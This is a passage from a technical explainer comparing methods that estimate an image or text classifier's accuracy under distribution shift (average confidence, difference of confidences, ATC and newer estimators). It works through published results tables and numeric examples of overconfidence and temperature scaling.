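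On ImageNet-A, the networks' mean confidence fell by about 39 points (the no-drop error minus the direct estimate's error), far less than the 86.5-point fall in accuracy. From this, the regression lines predicted an accuracy drop of about 48 points. That was closer, but the average accuracy estimate was still around 40%, when the networks classified only a few percent of the images correctly. Fitting the lines on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced the error to 29 points.

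The estimates fail by more when a network makes mistakes similar to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the filter had less effect on some newer architectures. A 152-layer Res2Net reached 22% accuracy, and DeiT-base, the larger of their vision transformers, reached 28%. The 47-point errors of AC and the direct estimate therefore come from an especially unfavourable pairing of networks and images.

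Few users will encounter data deliberately filtered in this way, but similar filtering can happen by accident. If a company collects photographs that customers reported as misclassified and runs a related classifier on them, it has selected for mistakes much as filtering with the two ResNet-50s did. In the calibrated example, the 200 misclassified images have the same confidence as the other 800, so no estimate based on confidence could distinguish them.

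## Do the results hold in later and wider tests?

The 2021 study used only ImageNet classifiers. In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested AC and the direct DoC estimate on thirteen source datasets of photographs, handwritten digits, satellite images, microscope images and text. Three studies from 2026 also use both estimates as baselines.

### A wider range of data

For most of the image datasets, Garg and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network. For the digits, they used a small fully connected network, and for product reviews and online comments they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model already trained on general text. They repeated each experiment with four random seeds and averaged the errors.

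The table gives MAEs in percentage points for the networks' raw confidences. Temperature scaling lowers most of these errors. ENTITY-30 is a BREEDS dataset with 30 broad classes. Its targets are corrupted and naturally shifted images, either of the subtypes the network saw in training or of new ones.

| Source and shift | AC | Direct DoC | AC minus DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
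| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | 33.5 | 5.9 | 27.6 | 3.1 |
| Product reviews (Amazon-WILDS) | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| ENTITY-30, familiar subtypes | 28.8 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | 44.0 | 36.8 | 7.2 | 17.8 |

(Differences are computed before rounding.)

The last column is for average thresholded confidence (ATC), Garg and colleagues' own method. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source data. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold.

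DoC had a lower error than AC in all twenty groups of shifts that Garg and colleagues tested. The improvement ranged from 1 point on handwritten digits to 28 points on satellite images.

DoC's small errors of 2.4 points on product reviews and 5.9 on satellite images may not be evidence that the method works well. If a shift barely affects accuracy, assuming no drop also gives a small error, and the main comparison doesn't include that baseline. Errors on text can also be large. On online comments, where DistilBERT was again the classifier, AC's estimates were off by 16.8 points and DoC's by 13.3.

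### Why AC's error doubled on ImageNet

AC's error on natural ImageNet shifts was 18.1 points in this study and 8.7 in the 2021 study. The direct estimate's error differed much less between the two studies, at 8.1 and 7.2 points.

The direct DoC estimate subtracts the source confidence gap from AC, and this gap accounts for most of the difference. The MAEs of the two estimates can differ by at most the size of the gap, so the results on ImageNet corruptions imply that Garg and colleagues' networks were overconfident by at least 11 points on ordinary source images. In the 2021 study, the two MAEs differed by only 1.5 points on natural shifts and 3.2 on corruptions.

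Between the studies, AC's error on natural shifts grew by 9.4 points and DoC's by 0.9, so the difference between them widened by 8.5 points. Differences in the networks and targets could easily explain DoC's increase. The 2021 average covers twelve networks and includes video frames and artistic renditions. Garg and colleagues tested the renditions separately, using only the 200 ImageNet classes that the renditions cover. In that test, the errors on natural shifts were 22.1 points for AC and 15.2 for DoC.

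The corruption results agree less well, which shows that DoC's low error on corruptions in the 2021 study does not hold generally. DoC's error was 13.6 points, about three times the 4.3 points in 2021, even though DoC had already removed the source gap. The 2021 figure covers only eight types of corruption, and three of the twelve networks had trained on distorted images. These choices may have made the corruptions easier, but neither study isolates their effect.

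On satellite images, where the targets come from later years and other regions, AC's error was 33.5 points. At least 27.6 of those points were already present on source data, because the classifier was far too confident even before the change of time and place.

On ENTITY-30, by contrast, moving from familiar to new subtypes raised the errors of AC and DoC by 15.2 points each. DoC subtracted about 7 points from AC's estimate in both tests, because the network and its source data were the same. It therefore could not correct for the extra overconfidence that the new subtypes caused. The other three BREEDS datasets show the same pattern, and DoC's error on new subtypes was between 32 and 37 points on all four.

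The table also suggests that DoC sometimes underestimates accuracy. On natural ImageNet shifts, AC's error was 10.0 points larger than DoC's, a point less than the difference on corruptions. If the source gap was at least 11 points in both tests, some of DoC's direct estimates on natural shifts must have been too low. This plausibly happened on the mildest version of ImageNet-V2, where the network may have been less overconfident than on the source.

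### Other estimators on the same data

ATC's error was lower than DoC's in every row of the table, often by a factor of two or more. Both methods reproduce source accuracy on the source data, so they differ in how they use the change in confidence. DoC uses the size of the change, while ATC uses only the number of inputs that cross the threshold. Squaring every confidence on both datasets would move the threshold but leave ATC's estimate the same, whereas DoC's estimate would usually change.

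Garg and colleagues also tried ATC with entropy in place of the largest probability. This gave a slightly lower error in every row of the table, for example 2.1 points instead of 3.9 on natural ImageNet shifts.

They prove that ATC works in a simple two-class case with two features. One feature always indicates the right class. The other usually does too, but it can mislead, as the background of an animal photograph might. A linear classifier that gives positive weight to both features makes mistakes only on inputs where the unreliable feature indicates the wrong class. The inputs below ATC's threshold all come from this same group, and they make up the same share of it as the errors do. If such inputs become twice as common in the target data, the number of errors and the number of inputs below the threshold both double.

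In a simulation of this case, ATC estimated accuracy exactly, while AC and DoC were wrong because the classifier was poorly calibrated. But the proof requires the reliable feature to have the same distribution within each class in the source and target data. If the feature's strongest values disappear from the target, ATC overestimates accuracy. ATC's 17.8-point error on new ENTITY-30 subtypes shows that real shifts can also break its assumptions.

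Importance re-weighting is closer to AC. It divides inputs into bands of confidence, measures the error rate in each band on source data, and averages these error rates, weighted by how common each band is in the target data. In effect, it replaces the classifier's confidence in each input with the classifier's accuracy on source inputs of similar confidence.

Importance re-weighting matched or beat DoC in all twenty groups, but never by much more than 5 points. On new ENTITY-30 subtypes, its error was still 32.3 points. Knowing the classifier's exact accuracy at each confidence level on the source helped little there, because accuracy at the same confidence levels was different on the target.

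Another approach, generalized disagreement equality, trains a second network on the same data with different random choices. Its estimate of the error rate is the share of target inputs on which the two networks disagree, so it does not use confidence. On ImageNet corruptions, its estimates were off by 6.3 points, less than half DoC's error. On product reviews, however, they were off by 17.9 points, compared with 2.4 for DoC. Training a second network also takes far more computation than averaging confidences.

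### Comparisons from 2026

The 2026 studies all test the direct DoC estimate, not the fitted one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* covers eighteen groups of image data. Li and colleagues test classifiers trained on datasets where some classes are much rarer than others, and Zang and colleagues test radar detectors. Each study proposes a new estimator, shown in the last column.

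| Test | AC | Direct DoC | ATC | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteen image settings | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 6.5 (FRAP) |
| Imbalanced CIFAR-10, corruptions | 32.6 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 (MOVAL Ensemble) |
| Imbalanced CIFAR-100, corruptions | 46.7 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 (MOVAL Ensemble) |
| Skin lesions, other institutions | 20.8 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 3.9 (MOVAL Ensemble) |
| Radar, two classes (balanced MAE) | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 2.2 (TPOT) |
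| Radar, five classes (balanced MAE) | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 6.2 (TPOT) |

In every row, the best-performing method came from the researchers who ran the test, as ATC did in 2022. They also chose the datasets, the networks and the settings of the other methods, so independent tests are needed to confirm how much better each best-performing method is.

The ranking of the older methods is more trustworthy, because these researchers had less reason to care whether ATC beat DoC. ATC beat DoC in all six rows. DoC's advantage over AC is much less consistent. It ranges from 38 points on imbalanced CIFAR-100 to less than 1 point in two-class radar, and AC is slightly ahead in the eighteen image settings.

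### Eighteen image settings and a suspicious control

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* proposes FRAP, which adds a second model, CLIP, trained on much more varied data to match images with captions. CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal across classes, so FRAP first rescales them to resemble those of the classifier under test. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, it scores how well the classifier agrees with this average and applies a threshold chosen on source data, as ATC does.

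The researchers tested these estimators on networks of several designs, with three random seeds and at different stages of training. FRAP had the lowest average error, 6.5 points, but it was the most accurate in only six of the eighteen settings. COTT, a 2023 method that relies on class proportions, came second with 6.7 points. A version of FRAP using another image-and-text model, SigLIP, with a fixed rescaling had an average error of 5.7 points.

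Much of FRAP's advantage over AC and DoC seems to come from its threshold rather than from the second model, CLIP. When the researchers replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.5. When they kept CLIP but removed the threshold, the error was 10.0 points.

One setting unintentionally serves as a control, because its target is the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set and there should be no shift. DoC and ATC should both be almost exact there, since both match source accuracy by construction. Yet DoC's estimate was off by 13.2 points and ATC's by 12.7.

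The most likely explanation is that the source measurements came from images the networks handled better than new ones, such as their training images. That could also explain why AC and DoC had almost identical errors on the CIFAR datasets. A network is often nearly 100% accurate and nearly 100% confident on its training images, so DoC has no gap between source confidence and accuracy to subtract. The ImageNet results look more ordinary, because AC's errors of 5.8 points on natural shifts and 8.1 on corruptions are close to those that Garg and colleagues found after temperature scaling.

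The problem affects the ranking, because four of FRAP's six wins were in the four CIFAR settings. Without those settings, the averages are 11.5 points for AC, 12.0 for DoC, 6.7 for ATC, 6.9 for FRAP and 5.2 for COTT. FRAP loses its lead to COTT, and AC and DoC remain well behind the other three methods.

On the digits, AC and DoC were both off by only 2.0 points, whereas ATC was off by 10.3 and FRAP by 12.4. In the 2022 study, AC and DoC were off by 21.2 and 20.2 points on the same three target datasets. That study used a fully connected network, while the 2026 study used a small convolutional network, and the networks were also trained differently. The same shift can therefore produce a small or large error depending on the classifier, so a published error for one network is a poor guide to the error for another.

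### Rare classes and medical images

Li and colleagues made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 imbalanced by removing training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. They left the labelled validation images balanced and tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of each dataset's test images. For skin lesions, they trained a seven-class network on one public collection and tested it on seven others from different institutions.

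AC's 46.7-point error on imbalanced CIFAR-100 is the largest in the 2026 table. DoC's error was 37.7 points smaller, so at least that much of AC's error was already present on the uncorrupted validation images. DoC could correct for this part because the validation images had the same balanced mix of classes as the target. Someone whose labelled data were as imbalanced as the training data would probably measure a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, and so subtract too little.

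On the skin lesions, DoC removed only 5.5 of AC's 20.8 points of error. It probably also underestimated accuracy on some of the seven collections. The standard deviation of the errors fell from 11.6 points with AC to 8.3 with DoC, which can happen when subtracting a constant changes the sign of some errors. When all the errors are positive and stay positive, subtracting a constant leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and AC and DoC have the same standard deviation on both CIFAR datasets.

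Li and colleagues also tried a class-specific DoC, which measures the source gap separately for each predicted class and subtracts the relevant gap from each prediction's confidence. Suppose a skin classifier is overconfident by 2 points when it predicts a harmless mole and by 20 points when it predicts melanoma. If 90% of its source predictions are moles, the average gap is 3.8 points, and ordinary DoC subtracts 3.8 points whatever the classifier predicts on the target. If half of the target predictions are moles and half are melanomas, the class-specific version subtracts 11 points on average, which is the right correction if the gap for each prediction has not changed.

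In the actual tests, this refinement lowered DoC's error only from 11.7 to 10.9 points on CIFAR-10, from 9.0 to 8.5 on CIFAR-100 and from 15.3 to 15.1 on skin lesions. A changed mix of predictions therefore caused little of the error. Most of the remaining error must come from overconfidence that grew within the predicted classes, which no correction measured on the source data can account for.

Class-specific corrections matter more when the mix of classes changes drastically. On a target with only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, the corrections reduced the tested methods' average estimation error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large.

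The winning method, MOVAL Ensemble, averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimators, most of them with class-specific corrections. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of estimators for each task. A user with a new task would have no target labels to guide that choice, and may therefore get larger errors than the ensemble's 2.5 to 3.9 points.

The same study extends the methods to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a scan. Accuracy is nearly useless there because most pixels are background, so Li and colleagues estimated the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Ordinary DoC hardly improved on AC. The errors were 15.9 points with AC and 15.5 with DoC for heart scans from other sites, and 51.8 and 51.7 for brain lesions on other scanners.

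Most pixels are background and easy to classify, so they dominate the source gap, and subtracting that gap does little to correct the estimate for the small region of interest. Correcting each class against its own F1 score reduced the error to 2.4 points on the heart scans, but only to 33.9 points on the brain lesions.

### Radar detectors in changing seas

Zang and colleagues used 71 radar recordings, each about a minute long, made off the coast of Yantai, China, over four days in November 2022. They trained eight detection networks, each on a single recording, to distinguish echoes of ships, buoys and an added simulated target from clutter, the echoes of the sea itself. They tested each network on the other 70 recordings, which gives 560 estimates for each method. The shifts are natural because they come from changes in the sea.

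The balanced MAE is not directly comparable with the other errors in the table, because it is the average of the MAEs for groups of recordings with similar true detector error rates, with every group weighted equally. If an estimator is off by 2 points on a group of 90 easy recordings and by 40 points on a group of 10 hard ones, the ordinary MAE is 5.8 points but the balanced MAE is 21. The balanced MAEs of more than 30 points for AC and DoC therefore do not mean that the error on a typical recording was that large.

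The balanced measure shows how the estimates behave when a detector is failing, which is when its operator most needs a warning. The errors of AC, DoC and ATC all rose sharply with the true error rate. DoC improved on AC by only 0.7 points with two classes and 3.2 with five, so correcting for overconfidence on the training recording helped little when the sea was rougher or otherwise different.

Zang and colleagues' method, TPOT, uses the proportion of each class in the labelled data, which AC and DoC do not use. It matches the detector's outputs to a set of labels in those proportions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It then counts an output as an error if its mismatch exceeds a threshold set on source data. COTT, the runner-up in the image comparison, works in essentially the same way.

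Suppose one echo in five contains a target, but in heavy seas the detector labels every echo as clutter with 95% confidence. AC estimates 95% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 80%. TPOT has to match a fifth of the outputs to the label "target". The mismatch is large for each of these outputs, so TPOT counts them as errors and estimates 80% accuracy.

This works only if the class proportions stay the same. In an empty sea, the same detector would always be right, but TPOT would still give an estimate of 80% accuracy, because it is calculated as if a fifth of the echoes contained targets. Zang and colleagues assume that the proportions change little between training and use, so the errors of 2.2 and 6.2 points apply to seas where the clutter changes but the proportion of targets stays about the same.

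## Why do both estimates usually come out too high?

AC is too high when the classifier is overconfident on the target, and the direct DoC estimate is too high when the classifier is more overconfident on the target than on the source. Both conditions seem to hold in the 2021 ImageNet study and in most of the 2022 tests. Overestimating accuracy can lead someone to rely on a failing classifier, while underestimating it usually leads to an unnecessary check at worst.

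### Evidence on the direction

Guillory and colleagues plotted the actual accuracy drop against the predicted drop for twelve networks on six natural datasets, which gives 72 points for each method, half of them from versions of ImageNet-V2. They report that for the confidence-based methods, the actual drop was larger than the predicted one at nearly all points. This appears to include the fitted DoC estimate, so the regression reduced the overestimates of accuracy but did not remove them.

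Garg and colleagues give only absolute errors in their tables, but the difference between AC's error and DoC's helps show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The direct DoC estimate is always AC minus the source confidence gap. Suppose that gap is 5 points. If AC is 20 points too high on some target, DoC is 15 points too high, and the absolute errors differ by 5. If AC is 3 points too high, DoC is 2 points too low, and the absolute errors differ by 1.

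So if both estimates are too high on every target, their MAEs differ by exactly the source gap, however severe the shift. The difference is smaller if DoC is too low on some targets. A network has only one source gap for a given set of classes, so two groups of targets with those classes should show the same difference if both estimates are always too high. The table gives AC's MAE minus DoC's, in percentage points, for the two types of network that Garg and colleagues tested. The first number in each pair is for natural shifts or familiar subtypes, and the second is for corruptions or new subtypes.

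| Source | Groups of targets | DenseNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural, corruptions | 2.63, 2.63 | 2.57, 2.57 |
| ENTITY-13 | Familiar, new subtypes | 5.89, 5.90 | 7.29, 7.31 |
| ENTITY-30 | Familiar, new subtypes | 7.19, 7.20 | 8.24, 8.26 |
| Nonliving-26 | Familiar, new subtypes | 6.53, 6.53 | 9.64, 9.66 |
| LIVING-17 | Familiar, new subtypes | 3.89, 3.94 | 8.24, 8.30 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Natural, corruptions | 6.90, 7.42 | 7.68, 8.20 |
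| ImageNet, all classes | Natural, corruptions | 10.00, 11.07 | 13.13, 14.23 |

In the first five rows, the differences agree to within a few hundredths of a point, even though the errors differ widely. On ENTITY-13, for example, AC's error with DenseNet was 25.0 points on familiar subtypes and 38.3 on new ones. Each of these groups contains 99 targets, so if DoC had been 5 points too low on just one target, the difference for its group would have fallen by about 0.1 points, more than the discrepancy in any of the five rows.

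The two ImageNet rows match less well, and the mismatch shows roughly how far DoC was too low on some natural shifts. With all classes, if DoC was too high on every corruption, the average difference between the errors of AC and DoC for DenseNet on the four natural targets was 1.07 points smaller than the source gap. Each point by which DoC is too low on a target reduces that target's difference by two points, as long as AC is still too high, so DoC was too low by a total of about 2 points across the four targets. An error of that size on one version of ImageNet-V2 could account for the whole shortfall.

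All of this is inference from published averages, and it has two weaknesses. Underestimates could go unnoticed if they lowered the difference by the same amount in both groups. The same pattern would appear if the networks were underconfident on the source and even more so on every target. That is unlikely, because networks of this kind tend to be overconfident on source data.

### Overconfidence learned on the source

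Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They identified depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (rescaling activations during training) as important factors.

The usual training loss helps explain why the miscalibration tends towards overconfidence. For each training image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when this probability is 0.9 and 0.010 when it is 0.99, so the network can still reduce its loss on an image it already classifies correctly. Once it classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant above one would lower the loss on every image without changing any predictions.

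Training can therefore keep raising confidence after accuracy on the training images reaches 100%. The network makes mistakes on new images from the same source, but it learned its level of confidence from images that it classifies without error. Weight decay keeps the logits from growing as large, which is consistent with its inclusion in Guo and colleagues' list.

This overconfidence adds to AC's error but cannot explain why the direct DoC estimate is too high, because DoC subtracts the source gap.

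### How much the gap widens

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty under shift, which included networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested on corrupted versions of the same images. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, cite this comparison as evidence that networks become more overconfident under shift than they already are on familiar data.

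Li and Hoiem measured how calibration changes on unfamiliar but valid inputs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on part of a population and tested them on held-out images from that part and on images from the rest. One was the gender classifier described earlier. A second learned to tell cats from dogs on 29 breeds, and its unfamiliar images showed eight other breeds. A third sorted animals into mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians, and its unfamiliar images showed kinds of animal absent from training.

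Li and Hoiem report expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by grouping inputs into ten bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging over the bins. ECE is at least as large as the confidence gap, and equals it if the classifier is overconfident in every bin. Li and Hoiem describe their networks as overconfident, so the last column of the table shows how far mean confidence must have fallen if ECE equals the gap.

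| Task | Accuracy, familiar to unfamiliar (%) | ECE, familiar to unfamiliar (points) | Implied fall in mean confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.2 to 85.3 | 1.3 to 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Cat or dog | 98.4 to 90.5 | 1.0 to 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Type of animal | 89.6 to 70.9 | 4.8 to 18.7 | 4.8 |

On this reading, confidence fell only a seventh to a quarter as much as accuracy did. For the gender classifier on unfamiliar ages, AC would have been 10.9 points too high and the direct DoC estimate 9.6 points too high. Subtracting the source gap would have helped little, because the networks were nearly calibrated on familiar images.

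Confidence tracked accuracy more closely on the natural ImageNet shifts of 2021, where it fell by about 16 points while accuracy fell by 23. This may be because a photograph of an unfamiliar breed is as sharp and ordinary as the training photographs, whereas a sketch differs from them in almost every respect. The large errors on new BREEDS subtypes fit this explanation, but neither study tests it.

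Not every shift widens the gap by much. In a fourth task, Li and Hoiem trained a network to recognise objects in one collection of Flickr photographs and tested it on another. ECE rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points.

### Why confidence does not fall far enough

Confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, not on how far it lies from the training data. Xie and colleagues explain this using the last layer, where the network represents each input as a list of numbers and computes one logit per class. The absolute value of a logit is proportional to the distance between this representation and the boundary for that class. Misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries than correctly classified ones, so mean confidence carries information about accuracy. But an unfamiliar input can lie far from every training example and every boundary, and the network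 then classifies it with high confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of network is almost always highly confident on inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

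A straight line leading away from an input eventually stays within one region. There, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the class whose logit grows fastest eventually leads by an ever larger margin, and its confidence approaches 1 unless two logits tie for the fastest growth. For example, if there are only two classes and the lead is 1 + 0.5 × distance, confidence is 0.88 at distance 2 and 0.998 at distance 10.

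Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that confidence therefore cannot become arbitrarily high on such inputs. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not predict how large the gap will be on blurred photographs or sketches.

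Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method that enforces low confidence far from the training data. It reduced confidence there while leaving the error rate on the original task about the same, so a network does not need high confidence on remote inputs to be accurate. However, the method does not solve the problem of estimating accuracy, because a network can have low confidence on random noise and still be overconfident on an unfamiliar breed of dog.

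If training leaves a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs unconstrained, as Li and Hoiem argue, its confidence will tend to be too high, because confidence is the largest of the class probabilities. Suppose a two-class network does no better than chance on some unfamiliar inputs, so it is right on half of them. Its confidence is 0.9 whether it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Since its confidence can't fall below 0.5, any probability other than 0.5 makes it overconfident. The effect is weaker when the network still has some ability on the unfamiliar inputs, because errors in the logits can then also lower the confidence of correct predictions.

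The softmax can add to the problem, because it exponentiates the logits and any errors in them. Xie and colleagues tested this on PACS and Office-Home, two collections that each show their classes in several visual styles. Their ResNet-18 was poorly calibrated on PACS and better on Office-Home. They replaced the exponential of each logit z with 1 + z + z²/2, which grows more slowly for large logits.

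For the cat photograph with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, this replacement lowers the confidence from 0.66 to 0.58. If the first logit is 3.0 instead, the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.70. The replacement improved the paper's own score for estimating accuracy on PACS but made it worse on Office-Home. The exponential is therefore harmful mainly when the logits are already unreliable. The paper's score is not average confidence, so the effect on average confidence could differ in size.

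### Cues that stop working

Some shifts leave a network's internal activations strong but make them misleading. Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels by the animal's shape and by the background. The shape adds 1 to the correct class's logit lead, and the background adds 3 to the lead of the class that usually appears in front of it (cows for grass, camels for sand).

When shape and background agree, the classifier picks the right class with a lead of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. When they disagree, it picks the wrong class with a lead of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. If they agree in 95% of source photographs, accuracy is 95% and mean confidence is 97.7%. If they agree in only half of the target photographs, accuracy falls to 50% but mean confidence only to 93.1%. AC is then 43 points too high, and the direct DoC estimate is 40 points too high.

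The classifier stays confident because the grass and sand are as visible as before. Its confidence reflects how well the background predicted the animal in training, and nothing in an unlabelled photograph shows that this connection has weakened. Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simple two-class case with the same structure, where AC and DoC failed.

### A shift in the mix of inputs

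The gap can also widen when the classifier behaves as before on every kind of input. Suppose it is calibrated on one group of inputs but badly overconfident on the rest, which make up a tenth of the source data and nine tenths of the target data.

| | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Group B | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Source (90% A, 10% B) | 89.5 | 92.5 | +3 |
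| Target (10% A, 90% B) | 45.5 | 72.5 | +27 |

AC estimates 72.5% accuracy on the target, which is 27 points too high. DoC is 92.5 − 72.5 = 20 points, so the direct estimate is 89.5 − 20 = 69.5%, which is 24 points too high. The classifier looks nearly calibrated on the source only because group B is rare there.

The overall gap is 30 points times the share of group B. DoC removes the 3 points that come from group B's share in the source, but not the error that comes from the increase in that share. In this example, confidence falls by 20 points while accuracy falls by 44. The classifier is less confident on group B than on group A, but the difference in confidence is smaller than the difference in accuracy.

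The same example shows how DoC can be too low on an easy target. If the target contains only group A, accuracy and mean confidence are both 95%, and AC is exact. The direct estimate is 89.5 + 2.5 = 92%, 3 points too low, because it subtracts a source gap that group B caused. Something similar may have happened on the easy "top images" version of ImageNet-V2.

Importance re-weighting would also correct for a change of mix this simple. Every group B input has confidence 0.70, and only 40% of labelled source predictions at that confidence are right, so the method would estimate the target accuracy exactly. Since it helped little on new ENTITY-30 subtypes, the errors there cannot simply have come from a rare source group with its own level of confidence.

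### Selecting a classifier's mistakes

The filter used to build ImageNet-A changes the mix of images drastically. Keeping only a classifier's mistakes breaks the link between its confidence and its accuracy, even if the classifier was calibrated before the filtering.

If we take 1,000 source inputs from the two-group example and delete every one that the classifier gets right, 45 of the 900 inputs in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B remain. Accuracy on these 105 inputs is zero, but mean confidence is still about 81%, so AC is about 81 points too high. DoC is about 12 points, so the direct estimate is about 78%. More than two fifths of the remaining inputs come from group A, on which the classifier was calibrated.

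Mean confidence fell by 12 points in this example because mistakes are more common in the less confident group. A classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong, so its mean confidence on a set of mistakes is lower than on a representative sample, but still well above zero. This would explain why the networks' confidence fell by about 39 points on ImageNet-A even though their accuracy fell by 87.

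Published accounts disagree on whether the filter removed low-confidence mistakes, which affects this explanation. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the makers of ImageNet-A also deleted photographs that the network misclassified with low confidence, which would have kept confidence high. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes a limit of 15% on the probability of the correct class, which matches the procedure that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Under this rule, a photograph could stay even if the network was unsure which wrong class to choose, so high confidence on ImageNet-A is a by-product of selecting mistakes.

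The filter also changes which cues are useful. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the filter removes images that a classifier can solve with simple spurious cues, such as a typical background. In the remaining photographs, these cues are more likely to be missing or to point to the wrong class, so other networks that rely on them will make the same mistakes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which were not used for the filtering, classified only 1.2% and 1.9% of ImageNet-A correctly.

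### When the estimates come out too low

Overestimation is common but not guaranteed, because none of these causes has to be present. A classifier can also be underconfident. Suppose group C, with 90% accuracy and 60% mean confidence, replaces group B in the earlier example. When its share of the data grows from one tenth to nine tenths, as before, accuracy falls from 94.5% to 90.5% while mean confidence falls from 91.5% to 63.5%. AC is now 27 points too low and the direct DoC estimate is 24 points too low, whereas in the earlier example they were too high by the same amounts.

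A shift could have this effect by weakening a network's activations without changing the predicted class. If fog halves all the logits of the cat photograph, from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, the prediction is still "cat" but the confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.50. If this happened to every photograph, accuracy would stay the same, but DoC would predict a drop. Researchers have measured underconfidence in practice in some newer kinds of model.

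AC and the direct DoC estimate can err in opposite directions. Dividing all of a ten-class classifier's logits by a very large constant leaves its predictions unchanged but makes its confidence about 10% on every input. If accuracy falls from 90% on the source to 60% on the target, AC is still about 10%, which is 50 points too low. Mean confidence is the same on both datasets, so DoC is zero and the direct estimate is 90%, which is 30 points too high. The direct estimate is too high even though the classifier is severely underconfident on both datasets, because it is less underconfident on the target than on the source.

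Differences in labelling can also make AC too low. In the earlier example, where two forums have identical comments but different moderators, suppose mean confidence is 70% on both. If accuracy is 90% on one forum and 50% on the other, AC is 20 points too low on the first and 20 points too high on the second. A user who has only unlabelled comments therefore cannot treat AC as an upper limit on accuracy.

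## Can temperature scaling or a fitted slope remove the bias?

Temperature scaling and a fitted slope usually reduce the overestimates, but neither removes them reliably. Temperature scaling uses labelled source data to adjust the classifier's confidences before they are averaged. A fitted slope leaves the confidences unchanged and uses labelled shifted data to estimate how much accuracy falls for each point that average confidence falls. Both methods measure the bias on one dataset and assume the measurement applies to another.

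### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat photograph's confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The order of the logits stays the same, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy do not change. The user chooses the T that minimises the log loss on held-out source data:

log loss = mean of −log(probability of the correct class after dividing the logits by T).

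If temperature scaling makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the source data, AC and the direct DoC estimate are identical. Garg and colleagues computed both estimates before and after scaling, and the table gives the MAEs in percentage points.

| Source and shift | AC, raw | AC, scaled | Direct DoC, raw | Direct DoC, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
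| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 23.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Cell images (RxRx1-WILDS) | 7.9 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | 44.0 | 26.3 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |

After scaling, the errors of AC and DoC were within 1 point of each other in 17 of the 20 groups of shifts, all except CIFAR-100, the satellite images and the cell images. Scaling therefore makes DoC's subtraction almost redundant, but on new subtypes both estimates are still off by about 26 points.

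Scaling also lowered DoC's error in most groups, because dividing the logits lowers middling confidences more than those close to 1. The same shift then produces a larger predicted drop in accuracy. Suppose a two-class network's larger logit leads by 6 on every source image and by 2 on every target image. Its confidence is 99.8% on the source and 88.1% on the target, so DoC is 11.7 points. With T = 2, the leads are 3 and 1, the confidences are 95.3% and 73.1%, and DoC is 22.2 points. Closing the source gap cannot explain the lower error, because DoC already subtracts that gap.

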